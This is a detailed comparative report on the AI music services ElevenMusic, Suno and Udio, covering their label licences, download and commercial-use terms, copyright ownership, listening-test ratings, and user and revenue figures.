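| Warner | None known | November 2025 | Late 2025 |
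| BMG | None known | 2026 | None known |
| Merlin | August 2025 | None known | Yes |
| Kobalt | August 2025 | None known | Yes |
| Believe | April 2026 | September 2026 | Yes |

Udio has now signed with all three of ElevenLabs' independent partners, as well as with Universal and Warner, so it has more licences than ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs signed with Believe a little more than four months before Suno did. Leaving aside its planned fan platform, ElevenLabs has announced no major-label licence for ElevenMusic, whereas Suno has one from Warner.

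ElevenLabs still has a legal advantage because it doesn't face billions of dollars in possible damages for past training, and no settlement has forced it to withdraw a model that customers relied on. New licences don't remove Suno's liability for past copying. Sony's lawyers argue that Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" shows that its earlier copying was unlawful.

The source of the training music matters most to businesses and to the music companies deciding whom to work with. For a hobbyist choosing an app, the difference is now small. All three companies have some licences, none has published a full list of its training music, and a user can't tell by listening whether a model was trained with permission.

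American courts could change this in 2027. If they reject the fair use defence, Suno may have to pay for the music it has already trained on, while ElevenLabs would not, provided that its claims about its own training data are true. If they accept the defence, ElevenLabs will have paid for permission that American law didn't require. ElevenLabs' two-year licence from Kobalt expires at about the time the parties in the Suno case finish asking the court to rule on fair use, so ElevenLabs may have to negotiate the next licence before the court decides.

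## What users may do with their songs

Licensing has also changed what users can do with a finished song. Udio stopped downloads after it settled with Universal, and Suno agreed to limit them in its settlement with Warner. ElevenLabs had no such lawsuit to settle, and in September 2026 it began letting users download nearly everything they make.

Users may want to download a song, use it commercially (in an advertisement, for example), release it on a streaming service such as Spotify, or claim copyright in it to stop others from copying it. Permission for one doesn't imply permission for the next. The companies' terms govern the first three, but copyright depends on the law, and no subscription includes it.

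### ElevenMusic before and after 11 September

Until September, Pro subscribers could download ten songs a month in WAV, a format that normally keeps the full quality of a recording, according to ElevenLabs and a review by The AI Musicpreneur. Someone who made 400 songs in a month could therefore download only 10 of them at that quality. The help page listed no WAV downloads for free users and didn't cover commercial use.

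ElevenLabs changed its download limits on the day it released Music v2.5. Free users can now download five lossless files a day and Pro subscribers 400 a month, according to Mulliner. The subscriber limit is 40 times the old one. The timing suited ElevenLabs, whether or not the company planned it, because Suno's much tighter limits had taken effect eight days earlier. Suno's free users can download fewer songs over the life of an account than ElevenMusic's free users can in two days.

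Mulliner also says that users on every plan have rights to their songs from the moment they create them, and keep those rights if they cancel or downgrade. But commercial use varies by plan, and Mulliner refers users to the app's terms of use for the details. Probably, free users can use a song commercially if they credit ElevenLabs, but only Pro subscribers can release one on streaming services. ElevenLabs makes a similar distinction between free and paid plans in its other music products.

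Some users can take their songs outside the app. White wrote in November that people can download their tracks and "take them elsewhere", or save them directly to the streaming service SoundCloud. White doesn't say whether the SoundCloud feature requires Pro. A free user who wants to release a song should check the app's terms of use first, because being able to download it doesn't necessarily mean they may publish it.

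The new allowances don't cover remixes of other users' tracks. They may also exclude songs made by uploading another artist's recording as a reference, but Mulliner doesn't explain what counts as referencing another artist's song.

### The separate terms for ElevenLabs plans

ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), dated 9 October, set out what customers of its general plans may do with music. These rules are separate from the app's but can easily be mistaken for them. Two of the general plans are called Free and Pro, like the app's, but have different allowances.

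| ElevenLabs plan | Who can use it | Downloads per month | Streaming release | Credit to ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | None | No | Required |
| Starter | Individuals | 30 minutes | No | Not required |
| Creator | Individuals | 250 minutes | Yes | Not required |
| Pro | Individuals | 500 minutes | Yes | Not required |
| Scale | Individuals, or organisations with fewer than 10 employees | 1,500 minutes | Yes | Not required |
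| Business | Individuals, or organisations with fewer than 50 employees | 4,000 minutes | Yes | Not required |

All six plans allow commercial use online and offline, except in films, television, radio and larger games. A game is small enough to be allowed if it has earned less than $500,000 and its developer or publisher made less than $1 million from games in its last financial year. Where ElevenLabs requires a credit, it suggests the wording "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", displayed at least as prominently as the text around it.

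Users on the free plan may put a song in an advertisement, but they may not download it. ElevenLabs' earlier *Eleven Music v1 Terms*, from November 2025, gave free users no commercial rights. In the same period, ElevenLabs reduced how much music some paying customers can make. The Creator plan's monthly limit fell from 250 minutes to 62, or about 24 songs of two and a half minutes.

When a customer moves to a more expensive plan, ElevenLabs applies the new plan's rights to everything already in the account. After a downgrade, however, each song follows the plan the customer had when they created it. Read literally, these rules would give a song made on the free plan streaming rights when its maker upgraded and remove them when the maker downgraded, even if the song were already on Spotify.

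Customers are also responsible for checking that a song doesn't infringe anyone's rights before they publish it, even though ElevenLabs says its model is "fully licensed".

### Does the ban on naming artists cover the app?

In the same Music Terms, ElevenLabs forbids prompts that contain the name of an artist, songwriter, record label or music publisher, or the title of a song or album. It also forbids distinctive lyrics if a reasonable person would conclude that the user meant a particular song. To get a sound like a famous singer's, a user has to describe it, for example as "husky baritone, slow piano, close microphone".

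Taken literally, the ban on titles would be impossible to obey. "Home" and "Hello" are both song titles, and a prompt about a friend leaving home could easily contain either. Only the rule about lyrics includes the reasonable-person test. ElevenLabs presumably wants to stop people from copying songs, but the ban as worded also covers anyone who uses a title by chance.

The ban seems to apply to ElevenMusic. ElevenLabs says the terms cover its music service whether a customer uses it alone or inside another ElevenLabs product, through the dashboard, the API or "other interfaces". The app is an ElevenLabs product that runs on the company's music model.

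The table of plans doesn't seem to describe the app, because it allows free users no downloads, while the app gives them five a day. The app also has its own terms of use. The rules on prompts could still apply to the app even if the table doesn't, but ElevenLabs hasn't made this clear.

App users would be wise to assume that the ban covers them. ElevenLabs promised Kobalt that its model wouldn't produce identifiable soundalikes, and it has as much reason to prevent them in the app as elsewhere. The ban would also forbid the prompts GEMA used against Suno in Munich. But a contractual ban doesn't stop a model from copying a song. The Munich court held Suno responsible rather than the person who typed the prompts, so ElevenLabs couldn't count on its ban as a defence there.

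### What Suno allows since September

Until September, Suno's subscribers could download as many songs as they liked. Since 3 September, Pro subscribers have had 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers 60, while free users have seven in total. The limits also apply to songs people made before that date.

Suno counts each song only once toward a user's monthly download limit, even if the user downloads it again, in another format or as separate stems. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. Premier subscribers can also download their work from Suno Studio without limit.

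According to Mubert's *Suno Download Limits*, only Suno accounts opened before 3 September get the seven free downloads. This is doubtful, because Mubert competes with Suno and Suno's FAQ says "each free account" gets them.

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) says the limits are meant to make it harder for "bad actors" to export songs in bulk. People have made large numbers of AI tracks, put them on streaming services and used fake plays to collect royalties, so the concern is real. But the limits also come from the Warner settlement. According to Music Business Worldwide, Warner announced in November 2025 that Suno would cap subscribers' downloads and allow none for songs made on the free plan. The seven trial downloads are therefore slightly more generous than the original deal.

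A subscriber can't release, sell or license a song until they have used a download on it. A Pro plan covers 500 songs but only 20 downloads, so Roo Knows calculates that 96% of its credits "can never legally become a released track". The arithmetic is right, but "never" is too strong, because subscribers can buy the other 480 downloads at $2.99 each, or $1,435.20 in total. Most people don't want to keep every attempt, though. Someone who makes 25 versions of each song and keeps the best one will use up the credits and the downloads at the same time.

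Premier costs $20 more than Pro with monthly billing, but seven extra downloads on Pro cost $20.93. Premier is therefore cheaper for anyone who downloads at least 27 songs a month.

Suno also forbids users to get around the cap by recording a song as it plays or by stream ripping, which the labels accuse Suno of doing on YouTube. Suno's new terms let it mark a song with the plan it came from and whether the user downloaded it properly. Users may not remove the mark to hide where the song came from. A user who breaks the rules could lose their account.

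Suno users who remix someone else's song may use the result only for personal, non-commercial purposes, even if they pay for Premier and download it. ElevenMusic doesn't let users download such remixes at all.

### Udio's closed platform

Udio disabled downloads in October 2025, when it settled with Universal. In early November it briefly let users download songs they had already made, according to LabelGrid's *AI Tool Commercial Rights*. In August 2026 Music Business Worldwide still described downloads as entirely disabled.

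LabelGrid, a distributor that delivers songs to streaming services, will consider a Udio song only if the user can show that they made and downloaded it before the cutoff, while paying for a subscription. It can't distribute newer songs because users have no permitted way to export them.

### A free song and a paid song on each service

Suppose someone uses a free plan to make the folk-pop song for their friend. They want to send the friend the file, let a local bakery use the song in an online advertisement, and put it on Spotify. They later make a second version on a paid plan. The table shows what they could do with each version, assuming neither is a remix of someone else's song.

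| | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free version:** send the file | Yes, using one of five daily downloads | Yes, using one of seven lifetime downloads | No |
| Bakery advertisement | Probably, with a credit | No | No |
| Spotify | Probably not | No | No |
| **Paid version:** send the file | Yes, using one of 400 monthly downloads | Yes, using one of 20 or 60 monthly downloads | No |
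| Bakery advertisement | Almost certainly | Yes, after downloading | No |
| Spotify | Very probably | Yes, after downloading | No |

The free plans of ElevenMusic and Suno are both enough for a user who only wants to give a song to a friend. On Udio, the friend would have to listen on the service itself. ElevenMusic's free plan probably has its biggest advantage when the song is for a bakery's advertisement, because Suno doesn't allow commercial use of songs made on its free plan, even if the user has downloaded them.

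Suno's rules are less clear for a user who makes a song for free and subscribes afterwards to release it. According to Suno's *Can I distribute my songs to Spotify, etc?*, a later subscription doesn't provide a retroactive commercial licence. But in the newer FAQ about the download limits, Suno grants commercial rights to "any song that you download from the platform as a paying subscriber", which could include songs made earlier for free. Perhaps Suno requires the user to be a subscriber both when they make the song and when they download it. The safe choice is to subscribe before making the version intended for release.

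After cancelling, Suno subscribers can keep and listen to their library, but they can download only what the free plan allows. A user who wants the paid version of a song should download it before the subscription ends. ElevenMusic users keep their rights after cancelling, but someone with hundreds of songs would then have to download them five at a time.

### What distributors and YouTube accept

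Even if the AI company allows a user to release a song, other companies can refuse it. Most musicians put their music on Spotify and Apple Music through a distributor, and distributors have their own rules about AI.

In April, Believe, which owns TuneCore, announced its block on unlicensed AI platforms and confirmed its licence with ElevenLabs on the same day, so ElevenMusic songs should have been acceptable from the start. Suno didn't announce a deal with Believe until September. If Believe treats a platform as licensed only when the two have an agreement, it could have rejected songs during the summer even from Suno subscribers with full commercial rights.

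All three companies now have licences from Believe, so the block should no longer affect new songs from ElevenMusic or Suno. Older Suno songs are a harder case because Suno made them with models it had trained without the labels' permission. Users can still download these songs within the new limits. A distributor that checks only the platform's name would accept them, but one that considers the training data might not.

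Markers in the audio could help distributors check where a song came from, and Suno's may also show which plan it was made on. EU law requires AI companies to add machine-readable markers to what their systems generate, and services already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. ElevenLabs says in its Music Terms that it may mark songs as AI-generated, but it doesn't promise to watermark every song. Its customers have to follow each streaming service's rules on labelling AI music even if ElevenLabs has watermarked the song.

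YouTube accepts AI songs, but since its announcement of 4 December, fully AI-made songs can earn only advertising revenue there, not subscription revenue. The person who made the folk-pop song could therefore have the right to publish it on YouTube and still earn less than a human band with the same number of plays. A musician who sings or plays part of a song has a better argument that it isn't fully AI-made than someone who only typed a prompt.

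### Who owns the copyright

Copyright would let users stop others from copying their songs, but in the United States it protects only works with a human author. A song made purely by AI therefore doesn't qualify, according to Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, which cites US Copyright Office guidance and a 2025 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

In that case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The court ruled against him because a machine can't be an author, but it didn't decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author of something made with AI. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result, however much effort they put into the wording.

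For the folk-pop song, the answer depends on who made each part:

| Part of the song | Likely US copyright |
|---|---|
| Lyrics the user wrote | Yes |
| Lyrics the app wrote from a prompt | No |
| Melody and recording the model made from a prompt | No |
| A recording the user performed and uploaded | Yes, for what remains audible in the result |
| The user's selection and arrangement of sections | Possibly, but only for the arrangement |

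The last row matters most for people who use Composer. Someone who compares several takes, reorders the sections and replaces the solo makes many more creative decisions than someone who types one sentence. Those decisions may protect them if someone copies the whole arrangement, but probably wouldn't prevent anyone from taking a single section that the model generated. A user who makes an instrumental from one prompt has the weakest claim, because it contains no lyrics they could own.

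The companies' promises about ownership are narrower than they may sound. ElevenLabs says that customers keep the rights in their songs "as between you and ElevenLabs", which means the company won't claim the songs for itself. ElevenLabs' terms can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise, and they don't bind people who never accepted them.

Suno became more cautious about ownership after its agreement with Warner. Within weeks, it revised its explanation of who owns a song, according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?* reports that Suno used to tell subscribers "you own the songs", but from December 2025 told them that they generally weren't the owners, even with commercial rights. Dynamoi also says that Suno owns songs made on its free plan. If a song has no human author, though, Suno has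 no US copyright in it either and must rely on its contract with the user.

People can still earn money from a song without owning a copyright. The Music Marketplace inside ElevenCreative depends on this, as The Decoder's headline *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* suggests. A buyer there gets a convenient file and permission to use it under the marketplace's terms. The bakery could likewise pay the user for the folk-pop song and put it in an advertisement. But the user probably couldn't promise the bakery on any plan that no competitor could use the tune, because a rival might be free to copy the melody without the lyrics the user wrote.

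## Sound quality and user numbers against Suno and Udio

ElevenMusic lets people download far more songs than Suno does, but this advantage matters less if people don't like its songs as much. In the newest public listening test, listeners preferred Suno's model to ElevenLabs' by about two to one. Suno is also far ahead in app downloads, ratings and songs made, though there are few figures for ElevenMusic and some are rough guesses.

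### How votes become ratings

People use scoring scales differently, so one listener's seven out of ten may be another's nine. A blind preference test avoids this problem by asking listeners which of two songs they prefer. Different models make the songs from the same prompt, and the listeners don't know which model made which.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test like this for music and explains the rules in its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model gets one attempt per prompt, with a target length of about three minutes. In the test of songs with vocals, it must also write the lyrics. The company adjusts the tracks to about the same loudness so that no model wins just by being louder. Listeners must hear at least ten seconds of each song before voting.

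A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together. The results look like Elo ratings, which rank chess players. On the standard Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. Only the gaps between ratings matter, because Artificial Analysis sets one model at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it.

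The choice of voters can affect the outcome. In *Music Arena* (2025), an academic version of this test, people type their own prompts, so the votes are closer to ordinary use. Artificial Analysis counts only the votes of private evaluators it has vetted, and it selects or reviews the prompts. This makes it harder for a company's fans to push a model up the ranking. But the methodology doesn't give the number of evaluators or describe their musical tastes.

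### Suno v6 against Music v2.5

Artificial Analysis has tested both companies' current models on songs with vocals. The table shows some of the 13 models in its *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* as of early November 2026. The last column is calculated from the ratings with the standard Elo formula.

| Model | Rating, with 95% margin | Votes involving the model | Expected wins against Music v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
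| Suno v6 | 1,144 ± 18 | 3,037 | 68% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1,132 ± 18 | 3,151 | 66% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1,102 ± 18 | 3,107 | 62% |
| Google Lyria 3.5 | 1,051 ± 18 | 3,164 | 55% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1,016 ± 18 | 3,220 | – |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1,002 ± 18 | 3,259 | 48% |
| Eleven Music, first version | 999 ± 18 | 3,214 | 48% |

Suno v6 ranked first and Music v2.5 seventh. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Even with Suno's rating at the bottom of its margin of error and ElevenLabs' at the top, Suno would win 63% of comparisons. Still, Suno's 68% win rate means listeners would prefer the ElevenLabs song about one time in three.

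The 68% is calculated from the two models' ratings, not from a count of votes between them. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how often the two were compared directly. If every model was paired equally often with each of the other 12, there would have been about 270 direct comparisons between these two.

Suno's free plan uses v6-mini, which scored 12 points below v6, a gap within the margin of error, and 116 points above Music v2.5. Suno's free users therefore get a model that listeners preferred to the best one ElevenLabs offers.

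ElevenLabs' own progress looks modest in this test. Its v2.5 model, which Mulliner called "our best music model yet", has the highest rating of the company's three models, but it is only 14 points ahead of v2, and their margins of error overlap. It is 17 points ahead of the first version, from August 2025. A listener comparing songs from the oldest and newest models would choose the newest about 52% of the time.

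Music v2 was a clearer improvement for music without vocals. In Artificial Analysis' Instrumental Leaderboard, an older ranking based on users' votes, v2 scored 1,050 ± 14 and the first version scored 1,002 ± 22, so v2 should beat the first version in about 57% of comparisons. Suno V5.5 scored 1,171 ± 15 and should beat v2 in two out of three. The ranking did not include v6 or v2.5.

### What the test leaves out

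In the test, listeners judge a single attempt by each model. But ElevenMusic Pro can return four versions per request and Suno returns two, so subscribers to either service can pick the best.

The extra versions could make up for much of Suno's lead. Suppose someone wants the folk-pop song for a friend and compares two versions from Suno v6 with four from Music v2.5. By the Elo formula, a listener is about 2.1 times as likely to choose a given Suno version as a given ElevenLabs version. Two Suno versions are then equivalent to about 4.2 ElevenLabs versions, and the user's favourite would come from Suno only 51% of the time. This estimate probably overstates ElevenMusic's chances because it treats each version as an independent attempt, while four versions from the same model and prompt are likely to have similar weaknesses.

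Free users are worse off because ElevenMusic gives them one version while Suno still gives them two. By the same calculation, their favourite would come from Suno about 80% of the time.

The test also leaves out editing. Someone who rewrites a dull second verse in Composer may end up with a better song than either model makes in one attempt. People can also write their own lyrics on either service, so weak lyrics that lose a model votes in the test don't have to end up in their songs.

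An overall rating can also hide differences between genres. Artificial Analysis publishes separate ratings for each genre with enough votes, and these would be a better guide for someone who only wants to make jazz, for example.

Individual impressions add little to these results. In Goldman (2026), *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, a journalist who also writes songs calls Suno's output "remarkably convincing". This is useful as a songwriter's opinion, but Goldman doesn't compare Suno's output with ElevenMusic's. On its App Store page, Suno advertises "the world's best AI music model", which is a marketing claim even though Suno leads this ranking.

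### Udio's last public rating

Udio is missing from the current vocal ranking. An earlier one appears in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), which presents a rival music model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It includes all three services, but with models that Suno and ElevenLabs have since replaced:

| Model | Rating, with 95% margin | Votes involving the model |
|---|---|---|
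| Suno V5.5 | 1,170 ± 7 | 8,999 |
| Eleven Music, first version | 1,022 ± 7 | 8,962 |
| Udio v1.5 Allegro | 968 ± 7 | 8,267 |

By these ratings, Eleven Music should beat Udio 58% of the time and lose to Suno 70% of the time. Udio came 13th out of 14 models. Roques recommends Udio to people who care about sound quality, but the votes don't support that recommendation, at least for v1.5 Allegro.

The first Eleven Music model scored 1,022 in the earlier Artificial Analysis ranking and 999 in November, but this doesn't show that it got worse, because the two rankings use different models as their fixed point of 1,000. The gaps between models also changed. MiniMax Music 2.6, another competitor, was 69 points ahead of the first Eleven Music model in the earlier ranking and one point behind it in the later one. Neither model had changed, so the difference must come from the voters, the prompts or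 the way Artificial Analysis ran the test. Small gaps in the middle of the table are therefore weak evidence of a difference in quality, but Suno led ElevenLabs by well over 100 points in both rankings.

The Qwen report also shows why a developer's own listening test deserves less trust. In Qwen's blind test with professional listeners, its model narrowly beat Suno V5.5, with 50.3% of the votes. In the outside ranking, where the same model competed under the name JazzCat, Suno was 54 points ahead, which gives it an expected win rate of 58%. The model also beat Mureka V8 in Qwen's test but rated below it in the outside ranking. Professionals may have different tastes, but a company that runs its own test can also choose the conditions.

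### How many songs people make

By March 2026, before the app existed, people had made nearly 14 million songs with Eleven Music, an average of a little under 1.9 million a month.

Roques reported in October that ElevenMusic's users make more than a million songs a month. Suno's users make 7 million a day, according to Lazarus, who links to a report on a Suno pitch deck. At that rate, they would match the 14 million in two days and make 210 million songs in a month. That is about 100 to 200 times as many as ElevenMusic's users make, if their monthly total is between one and two million.

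Neither figure shows how many people use a service. A million songs in a month could come from 2,500 ElevenMusic Pro subscribers using their full allowance of 400 songs each, or from 100,000 people averaging ten each. Suno's total is large partly because each request normally makes two songs, and it includes versions that the user may never play to the end.

The number of songs made is a poor measure of listening. A user may make 20 versions of a song and send only one to a friend, while a song that is played thousands of times could still count only once. Without figures for plays or listeners, it is impossible to know whether ElevenMusic has succeeded as a streaming service.

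### Downloads and ratings

Apple doesn't publish download counts for iPhone apps, so outsiders must estimate them. The app-tracking site AppGoblin has a page on ElevenLabs' app from about June 2026, two months after its release. For Suno and Udio, the table uses AppGoblin's *Suno* and *Udio* pages, a download figure from MWM's *Udio* and the more recent rating counts in *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

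| | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store ratings | 31 (about June) | 389,949 in the US (6 November) | 2,100 (March) |
| Average App Store rating | 4.3 out of 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Google Play ratings | No Android app | 2,631,306 (5 November) | No Android app |
| Downloads | 1,600 on iPhone and iPad, estimated | 28.8 million on Android (spring) | More than 354,000 on iPhone and iPad (undated) |
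| Estimated monthly users of that app | 469 | 3.9 million | 11,700 |

Suno's rating counts are about five months newer than ElevenMusic's, which favours Suno in the comparison, but the gap is too wide for any plausible growth over a summer to close. In the week before 6 November, Suno gained 5,883 ratings in the US App Store alone, about 190 times as many as ElevenMusic had received by June and nearly three times Udio's total in March.

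An app's rating count depends on how often the app prompts users for ratings, and it includes people who have since deleted the app. Apple also keeps separate counts for each country, and one copy of ElevenLabs' Czech App Store page had too few ratings to show an average. An undated copy of Udio's App Store page shows 1,700 ratings, fewer than AppGoblin's count, and includes a claim that "millions" already use the service. That could be true of the website, where Udio started, but it doesn't fit the app's estimated 11,700 monthly users.

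ElevenMusic's average of 4.3 stars means very little because it comes from only 31 ratings. One more one-star rating would have lowered it by a tenth of a star. Suno's 4.9 is much more stable, but it measures satisfaction with the whole app rather than the quality of its songs. In a keyword count of 100 recent Suno reviews, the most common complaint was the cost of subscriptions and paid features, which appeared in eight reviews. Only three complained about the latest update, although Suno had introduced download limits and replaced its models less than two months earlier.

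The estimate of 469 monthly users for ElevenMusic is hard to reconcile with a million songs a month. Even if all 469 had paid for Pro and used their full allowance, they would have made fewer than 190,000 songs. Perhaps the app grew quickly between June and October, or most people use the website, which AppGoblin doesn't count. The estimate may also have been much too low. Few people had probably installed the iPhone app by June, but the exact number is unreliable.

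### Subscribers and revenue

Suno's revenue for 2025 was roughly $150 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation*. That is half of the $300 million in annual recurring revenue it had reached by February. The two figures are compatible because annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned in the past year.

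Dividing $300 million by Suno's 2 million paying subscribers gives $150 each a year, or $12.50 a month. That is between the prices of Suno's Pro and Premier plans, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other. Those subscribers are 2% of the 100 million people who have ever used Suno, but the share of current users who pay must be higher, because many of the 100 million have surely stopped.

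Investors expect Suno to keep growing. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, which invested in autumn 2025, told Lazarus that Suno had grown fourfold since then, though Lazarus doesn't specify by what measure. Goldman is less sure that demand will last. Suno reached first place in the App Store's music category in dozens of countries, but the company credited viral trends, such as turning group chats into songs. A high chart position reflects recent downloads, and Goldman questions whether those users will use Suno daily, as people do Spotify.

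ElevenLabs has not released subscriber or revenue figures for ElevenMusic. The whole company had reportedly reached $700 million in annual recurring revenue by late November, up from $600 million in September, according to Noizii's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026). That is more than twice Suno's February figure, but it includes the voice products that make up most of ElevenLabs' business. If ElevenMusic had 100,000 Pro subscribers paying monthly, they would bring in about $12 million a year before app store fees, or less than 2% of the company's total. The app could therefore be a modest success or a failure without visibly affecting ElevenLabs' results.

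AppGoblin estimates that the ElevenMusic and Udio iPhone apps each earn less than $10,000 a month. It estimates a little over $200,000 a month for Suno's Android app, while Suno's total recurring revenue works out at $25 million a month. Many Suno customers presumably pay through the website or on an iPhone, but the gap is so large that AppGoblin's estimates are a poor guide to any of these companies' revenue. There is no better public figure for Udio's revenue, or for how many subscribers it kept after it stopped allowing downloads.

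### Still no Android app

ElevenMusic was available only on the web, iPhone and iPad in October, according to Roques. This doesn't seem to have changed, since White, in an article updated on 30 November, sends readers to the website or the App Store and doesn't mention Android. People with Android phones can use the website, which adapts to small screens, and their songs sync between phone and computer.

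Udio also lacks an Android app, but it has a website and an iPhone app that came out in May 2025. Suno has been on Android since December 2024 and has almost seven times as many ratings on Google Play as in the US App Store. The two stores may count ratings differently, but Android clearly brings Suno a very large audience. ElevenMusic can reach Android users only if they find its website.
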